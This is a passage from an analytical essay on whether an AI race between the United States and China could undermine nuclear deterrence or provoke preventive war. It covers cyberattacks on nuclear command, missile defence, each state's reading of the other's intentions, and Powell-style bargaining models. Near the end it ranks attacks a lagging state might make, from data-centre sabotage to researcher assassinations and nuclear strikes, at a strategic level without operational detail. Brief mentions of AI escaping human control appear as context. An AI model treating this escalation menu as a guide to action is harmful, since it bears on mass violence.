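The arithmetic above mostly assumes that the attacker has to defeat each weapon separately, which isn't the case if the weapons share a command network. Suppose all 200 weapons depend on one network for the order to fire. An attacker with a 95% chance of disabling that network has a 95% chance of preventing the entire arsenal from firing. If it had to defeat the 200 weapons one by one, with a 95% chance against each, its chance of complete success would be about 1 in 28,500.

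A single software flaw could therefore achieve what a huge missile attack could not. This makes cyberattack the most disputed route. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that it was both the most uncertain and the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command.

AI can already find flaws in software, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a demonstration. Even careful conventional security may therefore not keep out a leader's best AI.

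An AI that could break into a simulated network every time might still be unable to disable a nuclear arsenal. Winter-Levy said nuclear command systems are probably among a state's best protected networks, and he expects states to use AI to defend them too. An attack on nuclear command would have to escape notice, reach systems with little or no connection to the outside world, and work at a chosen moment on the first attempt.

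Fearon recommends more rigorous air gaps, which physically separate a system from outside networks. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, says that AI would have no reliable way around one. Air gaps can still fail, because people carry devices and software across them. That is probably how the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's uranium centrifuges.

States also keep backup ways to send an order. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the interview, said that America's nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and mobile command centres. Some states have bunkers 700 metres underground. An attacker with a 95% chance of blocking each of four independent channels would have an 81% chance of blocking them all. The extra channels would help much less if they shared a supplier or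 a piece of software, since one flaw might then disable all of them.

Even a completely successful attack on the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand, which could trigger retaliation if it detected that the leadership was gone.

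A cyberattack would also wear off as technicians repaired the damage, so the attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before then. Its most realistic use may be to delay a response while the attacker's missiles are in flight. Even Pimpale, who takes a disarming strike seriously, thinks attackers are unlikely to hack a rival's launch-on-warning systems outright. He expects AI to help attackers confuse or delay these systems, or make their operators doubt what they see.

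Testing would be a problem for the attacker here too. It can't try its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might mistake the trial for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to practise on a copy of the network, which could only be as accurate as its spies' information.

### Near-perfect missile defence

If the leading side could shoot down every missile, it would not need to find the launchers. Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He also cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99% of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped. At that rate, three missiles would still have got through, and if they had carried nuclear warheads, they could have destroyed Israel's main cities.

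Intercontinental missiles are harder to stop. A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect them, tell warheads from decoys and hit objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy said America was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

A first strike and a missile shield that would each fail alone could together give the leader a serious chance of escaping retaliation. A shield that stops 90% of warheads would let through 20 of 200. But if the leader strikes first, with a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, then each of the 200 has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving and getting past the shield. The chance that none lands is then about 82%.

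Whether such a shield is possible may depend on its cost. In an example from Pimpale, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can add missiles for much less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the cost advantage. He thinks this could make it affordable to keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

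Decoys could shift the cost advantage back to the attacker. If each missile released nine cheap, convincing decoys, the leader would need ten interceptors per missile, at a total cost of $1 million. The price of an interceptor matters less than whether AI can tell warheads from decoys, and rivals have strong reason to hide or falsify the test data it could learn from.

Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon suggests that a state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leading state's cities, since smugglers already bring in huge quantities of drugs. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. But the lagging state would have to prepare such methods before it needed them, and the discovery of a hidden nuclear device could start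 a war.

### Weapons that nobody has invented

The replies so far concern technologies people can already describe. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade. He imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and even a way to deactivate nuclear weapons from a distance.

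Fearon compares arguments of this kind to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that physics allows, he says, no policy could offer protection. Racing would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

This is a good reason not to base policy on unlimited speculation, but it doesn't show that the weapons are impossible. A military planner in 1900 could not have listed the weapons of 1945. If AI did bring decades of progress in a few years, at least one unexpected threat to nuclear forces seems likely.

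The delays in building and organising that slow other uses of AI would also slow new weapons. Weisiger notes that every successful weapon becomes the enemy's main target once it is in use. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets.

The outcome depends mainly on whether the leader could turn AI into new weapons faster than its rival could adapt. If the leader took one year to field a system that threatened its rival's mobile launchers, and the rival took three to disperse and disguise them, the rival would be vulnerable for two years. Many defensive measures are simple enough for a state without advanced AI, but bureaucracy or politics can still delay them.

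Winter-Levy expects testing, military doctrine and political doubts to slow the leading country down even after an overnight breakthrough. Before attacking, a president would have to trust that an AI system had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, knowing that American cities could be destroyed if it had missed any. Lalwani nevertheless told 80,000 Hours that a very fast leap in AI "could really change the calculus" of deterrence.

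Premise 2 looks false if the lead is a matter of months, progress is ordinary, and the rival has a large and well-hidden arsenal. It becomes plausible if AI progress is explosive and the rival is slow to respond. Premise 2 therefore depends on premise 1, because only very strong feedback in AI research would create a lead that could defeat a nuclear power.

### Coercion and subversion without war

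A country leading in AI might try to use its wealth to pressure a rival without provoking nuclear retaliation. However, America and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and have had little success in changing its behaviour on matters it cares about. Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can answer any sufficiently grave threat, economic or military, by raising the risk of nuclear war.

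Subversion is harder to deter than invasion, because a government can hardly threaten nuclear war over rumours or bribes whose source it can't prove. If the leading side's AI could turn a rival's officials and voters against their government, the rival's second-strike capability might remain intact but pass to a government friendlier to the leading side.

Fearon admits he does not know what a state could do if AI could brainwash its leaders, but he considers mass mind control fanciful and expects more distrust and division. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade people to act against their core interests, and adds that nationalists might resist harder if they suspected the messages came from a foreign AI. Both replies are plausible, but they rest on experience with human propagandists, who could not hold a separate, patient conversation with every citizen, as an AI might.

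### Which states would be exposed

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and for them premise 2 doesn't require revolutionary technology. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A state with a large lead in AI could combine drone swarms with better targeting and cyberattacks, and a non-nuclear victim would have no deterrent comparable to nuclear weapons. Its safety would depend heavily on allies, especially nuclear-armed ones, and on the leading state's restraint.

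AI might also help such a state defend itself. Fearon guesses that it would favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire. But this assumes that the defender has similar AI or can get it from an ally, which might not be true of a country that held back while its neighbour raced.

Military victory does not guarantee control afterwards. Mateusz's *Counter considerations on AI arms races* cites America's failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence that being much more powerful isn't enough to impose one's will. These cases cast more doubt on whether a leading state could dominate the world than on whether it could threaten another state's survival. America drove the Taliban from power in 2001, and they took 20 years to return. It also overthrew Saddam Hussein's government, which never returned to power.

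Nuclear powers with small arsenals would be at risk first. An attacker with a 13% chance of destroying all of a rival's 200 weapons would have an 82% chance of destroying all 20 if the rival had only 20. Missile defence also works better against a few missiles than against hundreds, so North Korea might lose its deterrent while Russia kept its own.

Deterrence depends on more than the size of an arsenal, however. Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear force, and a few that nobody can find may protect it better than many silos in known locations. North Korea also deters attack with conventional missiles that threaten Seoul, the South Korean capital, which is near the border.

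China and the United States are much less exposed, because each has at least hundreds of nuclear weapons and the money and expertise to adapt. Even if the country leading in AI managed to disarm one of them in a first strike, it would still face Russia and the other nuclear-armed states, so it would not have a decisive strategic advantage over the world.

### Harms short of conquest

A rival that keeps its nuclear deterrent can still lose a great deal. The auction between nuclear powers is most dangerous where both sides care intensely, as they may over Taiwan. Fearon notes that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on the island. America's nuclear weapons protect its own territory but give less protection to ships and bases thousands of kilometres away.

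Efforts to preserve deterrence can also create dangers. A state that doubts its second-strike capability may build more weapons, put them on higher alert or let junior officers fire them. Launchers that drive faster to avoid detection have more accidents. In a commentary on AGI and deterrence, LawAI also expects threatened states to adopt high-risk strategies to keep their ability to strike. They might do so even if the disarming strike they feared was technically impossible.

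They might also hand the decision to a machine. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep AI out of such decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would honor that promise. They suggest that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. An automated system could make retaliation more certain if an attack killed the leadership, but it could also start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

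Fearon thinks the gravest danger to national security probably comes from AI that helps individuals and small groups build biological or chemical weapons. Nuclear deterrence offers little protection against people who have no territory to lose, and the leading country's cities would be as vulnerable to them as its rival's.

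## How the United States and China judge each other's lead

No government knows exactly how strong its rival's AI is, what that AI could do in a war, or what the rival intends to do with it, so each has to act on a guess. Premise 3 is that the laggard believes the leader could overcome its defences and doesn't trust the leader to refrain. America is ahead now, so the premise mainly concerns China's beliefs, but American leaders also fear that China could take the lead.

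### Why belief matters apart from fact

Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that an AI race will cause a war only if it gives a country's leaders a motive for using force, such as insecurity or a feeling of invincibility, and they then decide that force is a good idea despite the risks. Both conditions depend on what the leaders believe, so Mueller thinks the real speed and effects of AGI matter less for stability than what leaders expect them to be.

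A state that is well behind may stay calm. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let America reach AGI first, because they expect China to make better use of it. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI developed by an American company. Either belief would give them more reason to spy on American laboratories than to attack them.

However, a rival may also mistake a company's abilities for its government's. Patell and Guest cite a study by Xiao of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed the best human players of the board game Go. The researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. If they drew that conclusion from a program that plays a board game, they would probably draw it from a commercial model that can break into computer networks.

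### The arithmetic of the three doubts

Rough numbers can illustrate the three doubts that Patell and Guest describe. Suppose China's government sees a 30% chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50% chance that America will get it if it is possible, and a 40% chance that America would use it to end China's independence if America gets it. The chance that all three are true is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. If America persuaded China to halve the last estimate, the total would fall to 3%.

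The table compares these two cases with two others.

| China's view | Advantage is possible | America gets it | America uses it against China | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30% | 50% | 40% | 6% |
| More trust in America | 30% | 50% | 20% | 3% |
| Little faith in the technology | 5% | 50% | 40% | 1% |
| Superintelligence expected soon | 80% | 80% | 40% | 26% |

In the last row, China's government sees more than four times as much danger as in the starting example, although it trusts America just as much. A startling demonstration of AI could change a government's view of the technology within days, while trust between rivals usually takes much longer to build.

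The first two estimates are linked, because the explosive progress that would make a decisive advantage possible would also help the leader widen its lead. An analyst who judged America's chances separately could underestimate the total danger.

America's intentions are the hardest to estimate from evidence, because no state has ever had such an advantage over all the others. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may expect American intentions to become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. Good behaviour today would then only partly reassure the rival.

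A state's alarm depends on this overall probability and on what it stands to lose. If China's government counts the loss of independence as 100, a 6% chance gives an expected loss of 6. Canada might count the loss as 20, so the same probability would give an expected loss of 1.2.

### Ambiguity and speed

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, argues that the danger is greatest before AGI arrives. In this "pre-AGI zone", states don't know what their rivals can do or what would provoke them. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when America and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and faced crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

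The example above shows how ambiguity can make a government's fears unstable. Suppose Chinese analysts think that America's chance of getting a decisive advantage, if one is possible, is either 10% or 90%, and they settle on 50% because they can't tell which. Their estimate of the overall danger is still 6%, but a single intelligence report could move it to 1.2% or 10.8%. If the government would take drastic action at 10%, a false report could lead it to act.

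Kreps concludes that faster progress towards AGI could be safer if other states can follow it through published test results, data-centre size and similar signs. She also hopes AGI would help governments foresee how rivals will interpret their actions. But clearer information calms a rival only if the truth is reassuring. If America's chance really were 90%, an accurate picture of its progress would increase China's alarm.

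In another chapter, Miles Brundage considers speed itself the danger. Companies that fear being overtaken cut corners. Outside testers now typically get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to delay releasing models for many months. Governments also need time to adapt. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on deterrence and diplomacy, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might then strike on incomplete information.

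Different forecasts explain part of this disagreement. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would make the ambiguous period very long. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which fits Brundage's forecast better.

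Faster progress also makes intelligence about a rival go out of date sooner. A three-month-old estimate of a rival's AI capability is too low by a factor of about 1.4 if that capability doubles every six months, and by a factor of eight if it doubles every month. Rivals would therefore need more openness as progress sped up, but competition pushes companies to disclose less, as Anthropic's redactions suggest.

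### What America is racing for

A state can be far behind and still be racing as hard as it can, so the size of America's lead doesn't show whether only one side is racing.

President Trump's administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, but winning did not clearly mean reaching AGI. In The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke observe that the administration seemed more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor and put more emphasis on keeping American technology dominant worldwide. Joe Biden's administration had reportedly restricted chip exports partly to secure a lead in AGI. The Action Plan also supports open-source models, according to Brookings, so Washington cares about how widely people use American AI as well as how capable it is.

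Official language has since moved towards superintelligence. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The renaming alone does not amount to a programme to build superintelligence, and Trump has sounded unsure about it. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the blogger jacquesthibs quotes him as saying, "It may be too super."

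America's leading AI companies are more open about wanting AGI than China's. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and that American spending on computing infrastructure for AI may pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. These figures only loosely measure the effort to reach AGI, because the data centres also serve paying customers.

The American government and some of the companies driving the country's rapid AI development disagree about how cautious to be. By September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development, while Trump dismissed warnings of an AI threat as a "sick conspiracy", according to CBS News. Later that month, the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement with both companies and several others.

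### The case that China is not racing to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that the race to AGI was really between American companies. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers considered current AI methods a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target. The government was helping businesses get the data and computing power to adopt AI, and the two researchers saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

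Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agrees, and told Congress in April 2026 that achieving AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). *Full Stack*, a RAND report by Chan, Smith and colleagues, finds that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 but that its policymakers are not focused on winning a race to AGI. In *Does China care about AGI?* (High Capacity, 2026), Chan adds that Chinese technology leaders talk openly about AGI. He also wrote the Brookings essay, so all four publications largely reflect one expert's judgement.

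In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, China increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth and encouraged its spread at home. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Chinese officials want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

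This policy has shown results in Chinese factories. In early December 2026, China's industry ministry reported that more than 30% of large industrial companies were using AI, a year after it began a programme to bring AI into manufacturing. 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*, a Bulgarian report on the announcement, adds that Chinese companies had developed more than 400 humanoid robot models.

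China's treatment of foreign chips may be stronger evidence of how it sees the race than its plans are. After America relaxed its restrictions on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that China had not bought any. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a year or two would probably have bought as many as it could. Beijing seems to expect a longer contest, in which dependence on American chips would hurt it more than a temporary shortage.

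### The case that China is racing

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the opposite case from Chinese policy documents and public statements. The main steps are:

- **July 2017:** A national AI plan includes general AI models and theory among its research aims.
- **October 2018:** Xi tells the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI is a strategic lever in global technological competition.
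- **2020:** The city of Beijing and national ministries back a new research institute for general AI.
- **May 2023:** Beijing's city government publishes measures that include "exploring new paths toward AGI".
- **April 2025:** Xi urges the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI.
- **August 2025:** The national "AI+" plan sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.
- **September 2025:** Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calls AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

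This history is strong evidence that Beijing cares about general AI, but weaker evidence that it is racing to build it. Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, and the AI+ plan is mostly about using models and AI agents in industry, science and government. The Jamestown Foundation treats these as steps towards AGI, but a government could take all of them just to improve its factories.

Translation adds to the uncertainty. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* notes that translators render the same Chinese phrase sometimes as "artificial general intelligence" and sometimes as "general artificial intelligence", depending on the context. The second could include any model that handles many kinds of task, even one far less able than a person. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two specialists on Chinese science, put this phrase first among the misconceptions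 they discuss in CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*. CSET nonetheless believes that a race is under way, and its *Wuhan's AI Development* describes AGI as a goal of Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* usefully separates three questions about China in an imaginary debate between a believer and a sceptic: whether policymakers are committed to AGI, whether leading laboratories think it is near, and whether investors are paying for it. The believer's best evidence concerns the laboratories. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, talks about AGI as Wu does. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Chinese companies seem to jacquesthibs to believe increasingly in AGI but not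 in superintelligence, although Alibaba's stated goal is an obvious exception.

The strongest evidence for doubting that China is racing is its spending on AI infrastructure, which is a fraction of America's. The Chinese government's intentions are harder to judge. The industry ministry's plans from December 2026 include advanced chips, fundamental algorithms, brain-inspired AI, and "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. This is serious frontier research, although the ministry's headline figures were about factories.

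The race looks uneven but not one-sided. Companies in both countries are trying to build more capable AI quickly, but the American ones have far more money and chips, and Beijing has not organised its effort around reaching AGI first. This could change quickly. The Jamestown Foundation argues that China treats frontier research and adoption as complementary, and the chips, data and engineers China gathers for its factories would also be useful in a hurried attempt to build AGI.

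Graylin uses the stag hunt to argue that America is making a mistake. In his version, the stag is superintelligence, which America is chasing alone, while China catches hares by spreading practical AI. But a lone hunter in the stag hunt catches nothing, so the comparison leaves out the fear that a country racing alone might be able to build superintelligence.

### How American leaders describe China

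American leaders warn more about what would happen if China pulled ahead than about what it can do now. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that if there had to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to America and the world. In the same essay, he called for slower development worldwide. He also urged America to keep restricting China's access to chips.

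Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, found that people in Washington wanted a larger lead before America slowed down, but nobody she asked had a clear answer about how large it should be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she suggests that Americans feel threatened by Chinese strengths that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. Americans also worry about Chinese scientists going home, yet of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

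Qian's evidence about American attitudes comes largely from conversations, so it can't show how common this anxiety is. Not all of it is irrational. Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months, less than most estimates, and a lead that small could disappear during a short pause. A country that is ahead may also want a margin for error in its estimates.

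Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that American AI companies warn about China when they ask for new power supplies, weaker state regulation and access to copyrighted data. A company can sincerely fear China, but because it also profits from saying so, its statements are an unreliable guide to how worried it is. Graylin makes the same point about the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, whose loudest supporters include AI companies and their investors.

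### How Chinese officials describe America's lead

Chinese leaders admit to being behind and appear to be trying to catch up. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, described them as "acutely concerned" about falling further behind the United States. Zhu, in *AI Empowerment of National Security*, quotes Xi telling the Politburo to "face the gaps squarely" at the April 2025 meeting where he also urged it to win the advantage.

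In public, Chinese officials mostly accuse America of using its lead to hold others back. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2025 that certain countries were "exploiting their first-mover advantage to establish cyber hegemony" (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). In November 2026 Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a research institute linked to China's intelligence services, accused unnamed countries of using superior technology to contain their rivals by cutting economic ties, breaking supply chains and applying their own laws abroad. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he also urged officials to prepare for the worst and called for less dependence on foreign technology.

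These complaints concern trade, rules and supply chains, not an AI that could disarm China. Chen came closer to the military danger when he called military AI a key front in great-power rivalry in an April 2026 article, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). He still treated the contest over technology as one danger among several. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists it alongside foreign-backed subversion, "hegemonic coercion", separatism, terrorism and espionage.

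Chen may worry more about the survival of Communist Party rule than about a disarming strike. In September 2026 he warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026). That would count as an existential threat to the state in this debate, but it could come from Chinese citizens using Chinese AI rather than from America, and slowing down America would do little to prevent that.

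China's government has also objected to American talk of a Chinese threat. After Amodei urged democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, the Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI. The Korea Times translates what seems to be the same phrase more bluntly as "fearmongering". The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

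Beijing has rejected calls to slow down even though Xi has warned about loss of control and said in July 2026 that countries must keep AI under human control. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees a slowdown as an American attempt to assert dominance. The suspicion is understandable, because if both countries stopped improving their AI, America would keep its lead for as long as the pause lasted.

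Gao Wen, who advises China's government on AI, takes a similar position. He said at a forum in Hong Kong that development mattered most and that fears about AI should not hold it back, according to *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian news report from sia.ru. But he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gao and Xi could both take loss of control seriously and still think a general slowdown was the wrong remedy.

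### What leaders may believe in private

At a Washington event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why America's lead had not already done more to destabilise relations with China. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and heard American laboratories' predictions, he would find the lead "nearly intolerable". AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) reports that the panel largely left the question unanswered, and suggests that Chinese policymakers care much more about getting AI widely used soon than about AGI in the long term.

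Other explanations also fit the public record. Chinese leaders may believe that AGI is near but trust their nuclear forces to protect them. They may expect to catch up in time. Or they may be deeply alarmed but say little, because admitting their alarm would reveal weakness and show the United States how much its lead was worth. The Politburo deliberates in secret, so outsiders do not know how its members would answer any of the three questions about a decisive advantage. American officials' private judgements are hidden too, since the officials may rely on classified intelligence.

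China's distrust of America is the best documented of these beliefs. Chinese officials who accuse America of using its current lead to contain China are unlikely to expect generosity if America gains overwhelming power. It is less certain that they doubt the technology. Jiang Yuhao, a prominent Chinese scholar, argued in 2026 that heavy spending on AI had not yet raised productivity much outside the technology industry. Jiang may be right about the economy so far, but that is little evidence of what a future superintelligence could do to a rival's defences.

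If Chinese leaders are calm because they doubt the technology, new evidence could end their calm even if American behaviour did not change. If they now see a 10% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and the starting example's other estimates stay the same, the overall danger is 2%. If new evidence raised that 10% estimate to 50%, the overall danger would rise to 10%.

Official Chinese publications have begun to take extreme AI risks more seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on such risks to appear in a Chinese outlet of that authority. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may treat it as the journal's own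 opinion rather than a change of policy.

The *Qiushi* warning was about AI escaping human control, whoever built it. A leader who accepted the warning would have the fear in premise 3 only if they also believed that America could keep such a system under control and turn it against China.

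## When a state that is falling behind might attack

Suppose the laggard's government does fear that the leader will soon be able to dominate it. The leader could promise to leave the laggard alone, but under premise 4 the laggard couldn't rely on that promise. Under premise 5, the laggard must then race, attack or reach a deal that doesn't depend on trust. An attack is the quickest way for a competition between laboratories to become a war between states, but the laggard would lose more than it gained from most kinds of attack.

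### Why states that know all the facts might still fight

Wars are puzzling because they destroy things that both sides want. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a country with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour. Both countries would do better to split what they want roughly 80 to 20 than to fight over it.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational leaders may fail to reach such a bargain. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and determination, so that each side misjudges what the other will accept. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war but one of them will later have a reason to break it. No court or police force has the power to make states keep their word. The LessWrong essay's author thinks that commitment problems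 in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) isolates this cause by assuming that both states know the relevant facts, including each other's strength. A rising state wants to avoid war while it is still fairly weak, so it offers the declining state generous terms. Once it is much stronger, it can demand better terms and back the demand with force. It can therefore credibly promise to leave the declining state only what it couldn't gain by fighting.

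Powell's condition for war is:

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ is what the rising state could secure by fighting, M₂ is what the declining state could secure, B is the total to be divided between them, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is how far power shifts from one period to the next. The right side is what the two states together would lose by fighting. If the shift is larger than that loss, no credible offer can persuade the declining state not to attack.

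Better information can't solve this problem, and may even bring war sooner. Powell points to Britain in 1939, which became less willing to satisfy Hitler's aims because it grew more confident that it understood them.

### A worked example

Suppose a prize worth 1 is at stake in each of the next ten years, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The laggard has a 50% chance of winning a war now. Next year the leader's new AI will cut that chance to 10%, where it will stay. For simplicity, suppose fighting would do the leader no damage.

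If the laggard fights now, it can expect half of 10, or 5, minus its losses from the war. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 this year, and only if the leader concedes everything. From next year, the leader could expect to win 90% of the remaining 9 by fighting, or 8.1, so it has no reason to settle for less. That leaves 0.9 for the laggard. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 to the laggard, and fighting now is better only if its losses from the war are less than 3.1.

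Powell's condition gives the same answer. The amount the leader can secure by fighting rises by 3.1, from 5 to 8.1, and the right side of the inequality is the laggard's cost of war.

An even split every year would give the laggard 5 without fighting, and the leader might sincerely offer this. But by next year the leader could get far more by force, and it might have a new government that never made the offer.

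The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the laggard's chance of winning fell by five percentage points a year, it would take eight years to drop from 50% to 10%. By waiting one year, the laggard could get up to 1 now and still have a 45% chance of winning the remaining 9, for an expected total of up to 5.05. That is more than the 5 it could expect from fighting now, even if the war cost nothing.

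The example also assumes that the leader could use its advantage without losing anything. Suppose the leader would lose 2 in a war next year, because a few of the laggard's nuclear weapons might survive its first strike. The leader could then credibly promise the laggard 2 more, since it would gain nothing by taking that share by force. Peace would give the laggard up to 3.9, so it would do better by attacking now only if its losses from the war were less than 1.1.

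Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a leader may be almost certain to win and still decide that domination is not worth the losses. A confrontation could divert resources from rapid growth, end profitable trade or put some of its cities at risk. Premise 4 is therefore strongest where the leader would lose almost nothing by dominating. It is weaker if the lagging state has a secure nuclear deterrent, because the leader then has less reason to break its promise.

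The leader could also limit its own future power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states don't do this more often to prevent wars, given that some have created demilitarised zones or abandoned arms programmes. If the leader slowed down so that the laggard's chance of winning fell only to 40%, peace would be worth up to 4.6 to the laggard, which would be better off attacking only if its losses from the war were less than 0.4.

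Powell's article also describes how a state may fight because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If the laggard had to spend an extra 0.05 a year hiding its nuclear forces from the leader's AI, peace would be worth 0.5 less to it over the ten years, and it would accept a war costing up to 3.6.

The other mechanism is domestic politics. A ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for the country if victory would improve its chances of staying in power. This might apply to a government that expects its citizens to blame it for losing the AI race.

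### Nuclear war and cheaper attacks

The whole prize in the example is worth 10, and a nuclear war could easily do the laggard more damage than that. If the damage were 20, fighting now would be worth 5 − 20, or −15, while surrendering everything would be worth 0. A government would have to value its independence far more than its people's lives to prefer the war.

An attack with ordinary weapons has to pass the same test, because it could lead to nuclear war. Suppose the conventional war itself would be a loss of 1 for the laggard. Attacking would then be worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear escalation were below about 10.5%, the point at which the expected loss from nuclear war is 2.1 (10.5% of 20). Few governments could be confident that the chance was that low after bombing another nuclear power's territory.

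Katzke and Futerman accept that a full nuclear exchange would be as dangerous to China as an American superintelligence, but argue that China might expect a limited attack to stay limited. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and might take the risk if it thought it could destroy enough computing infrastructure to erase America's lead. It would have to act before America had the superintelligence, because if an attack could still deter America afterwards, the superintelligence wouldn't have given America a decisive advantage.

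Delaney ranks the options by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks on data centres and training runs, followed by untraceable sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut cables. Assassinations of leading researchers come next, then missile strikes, then battlefield nuclear weapons. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics across the country.

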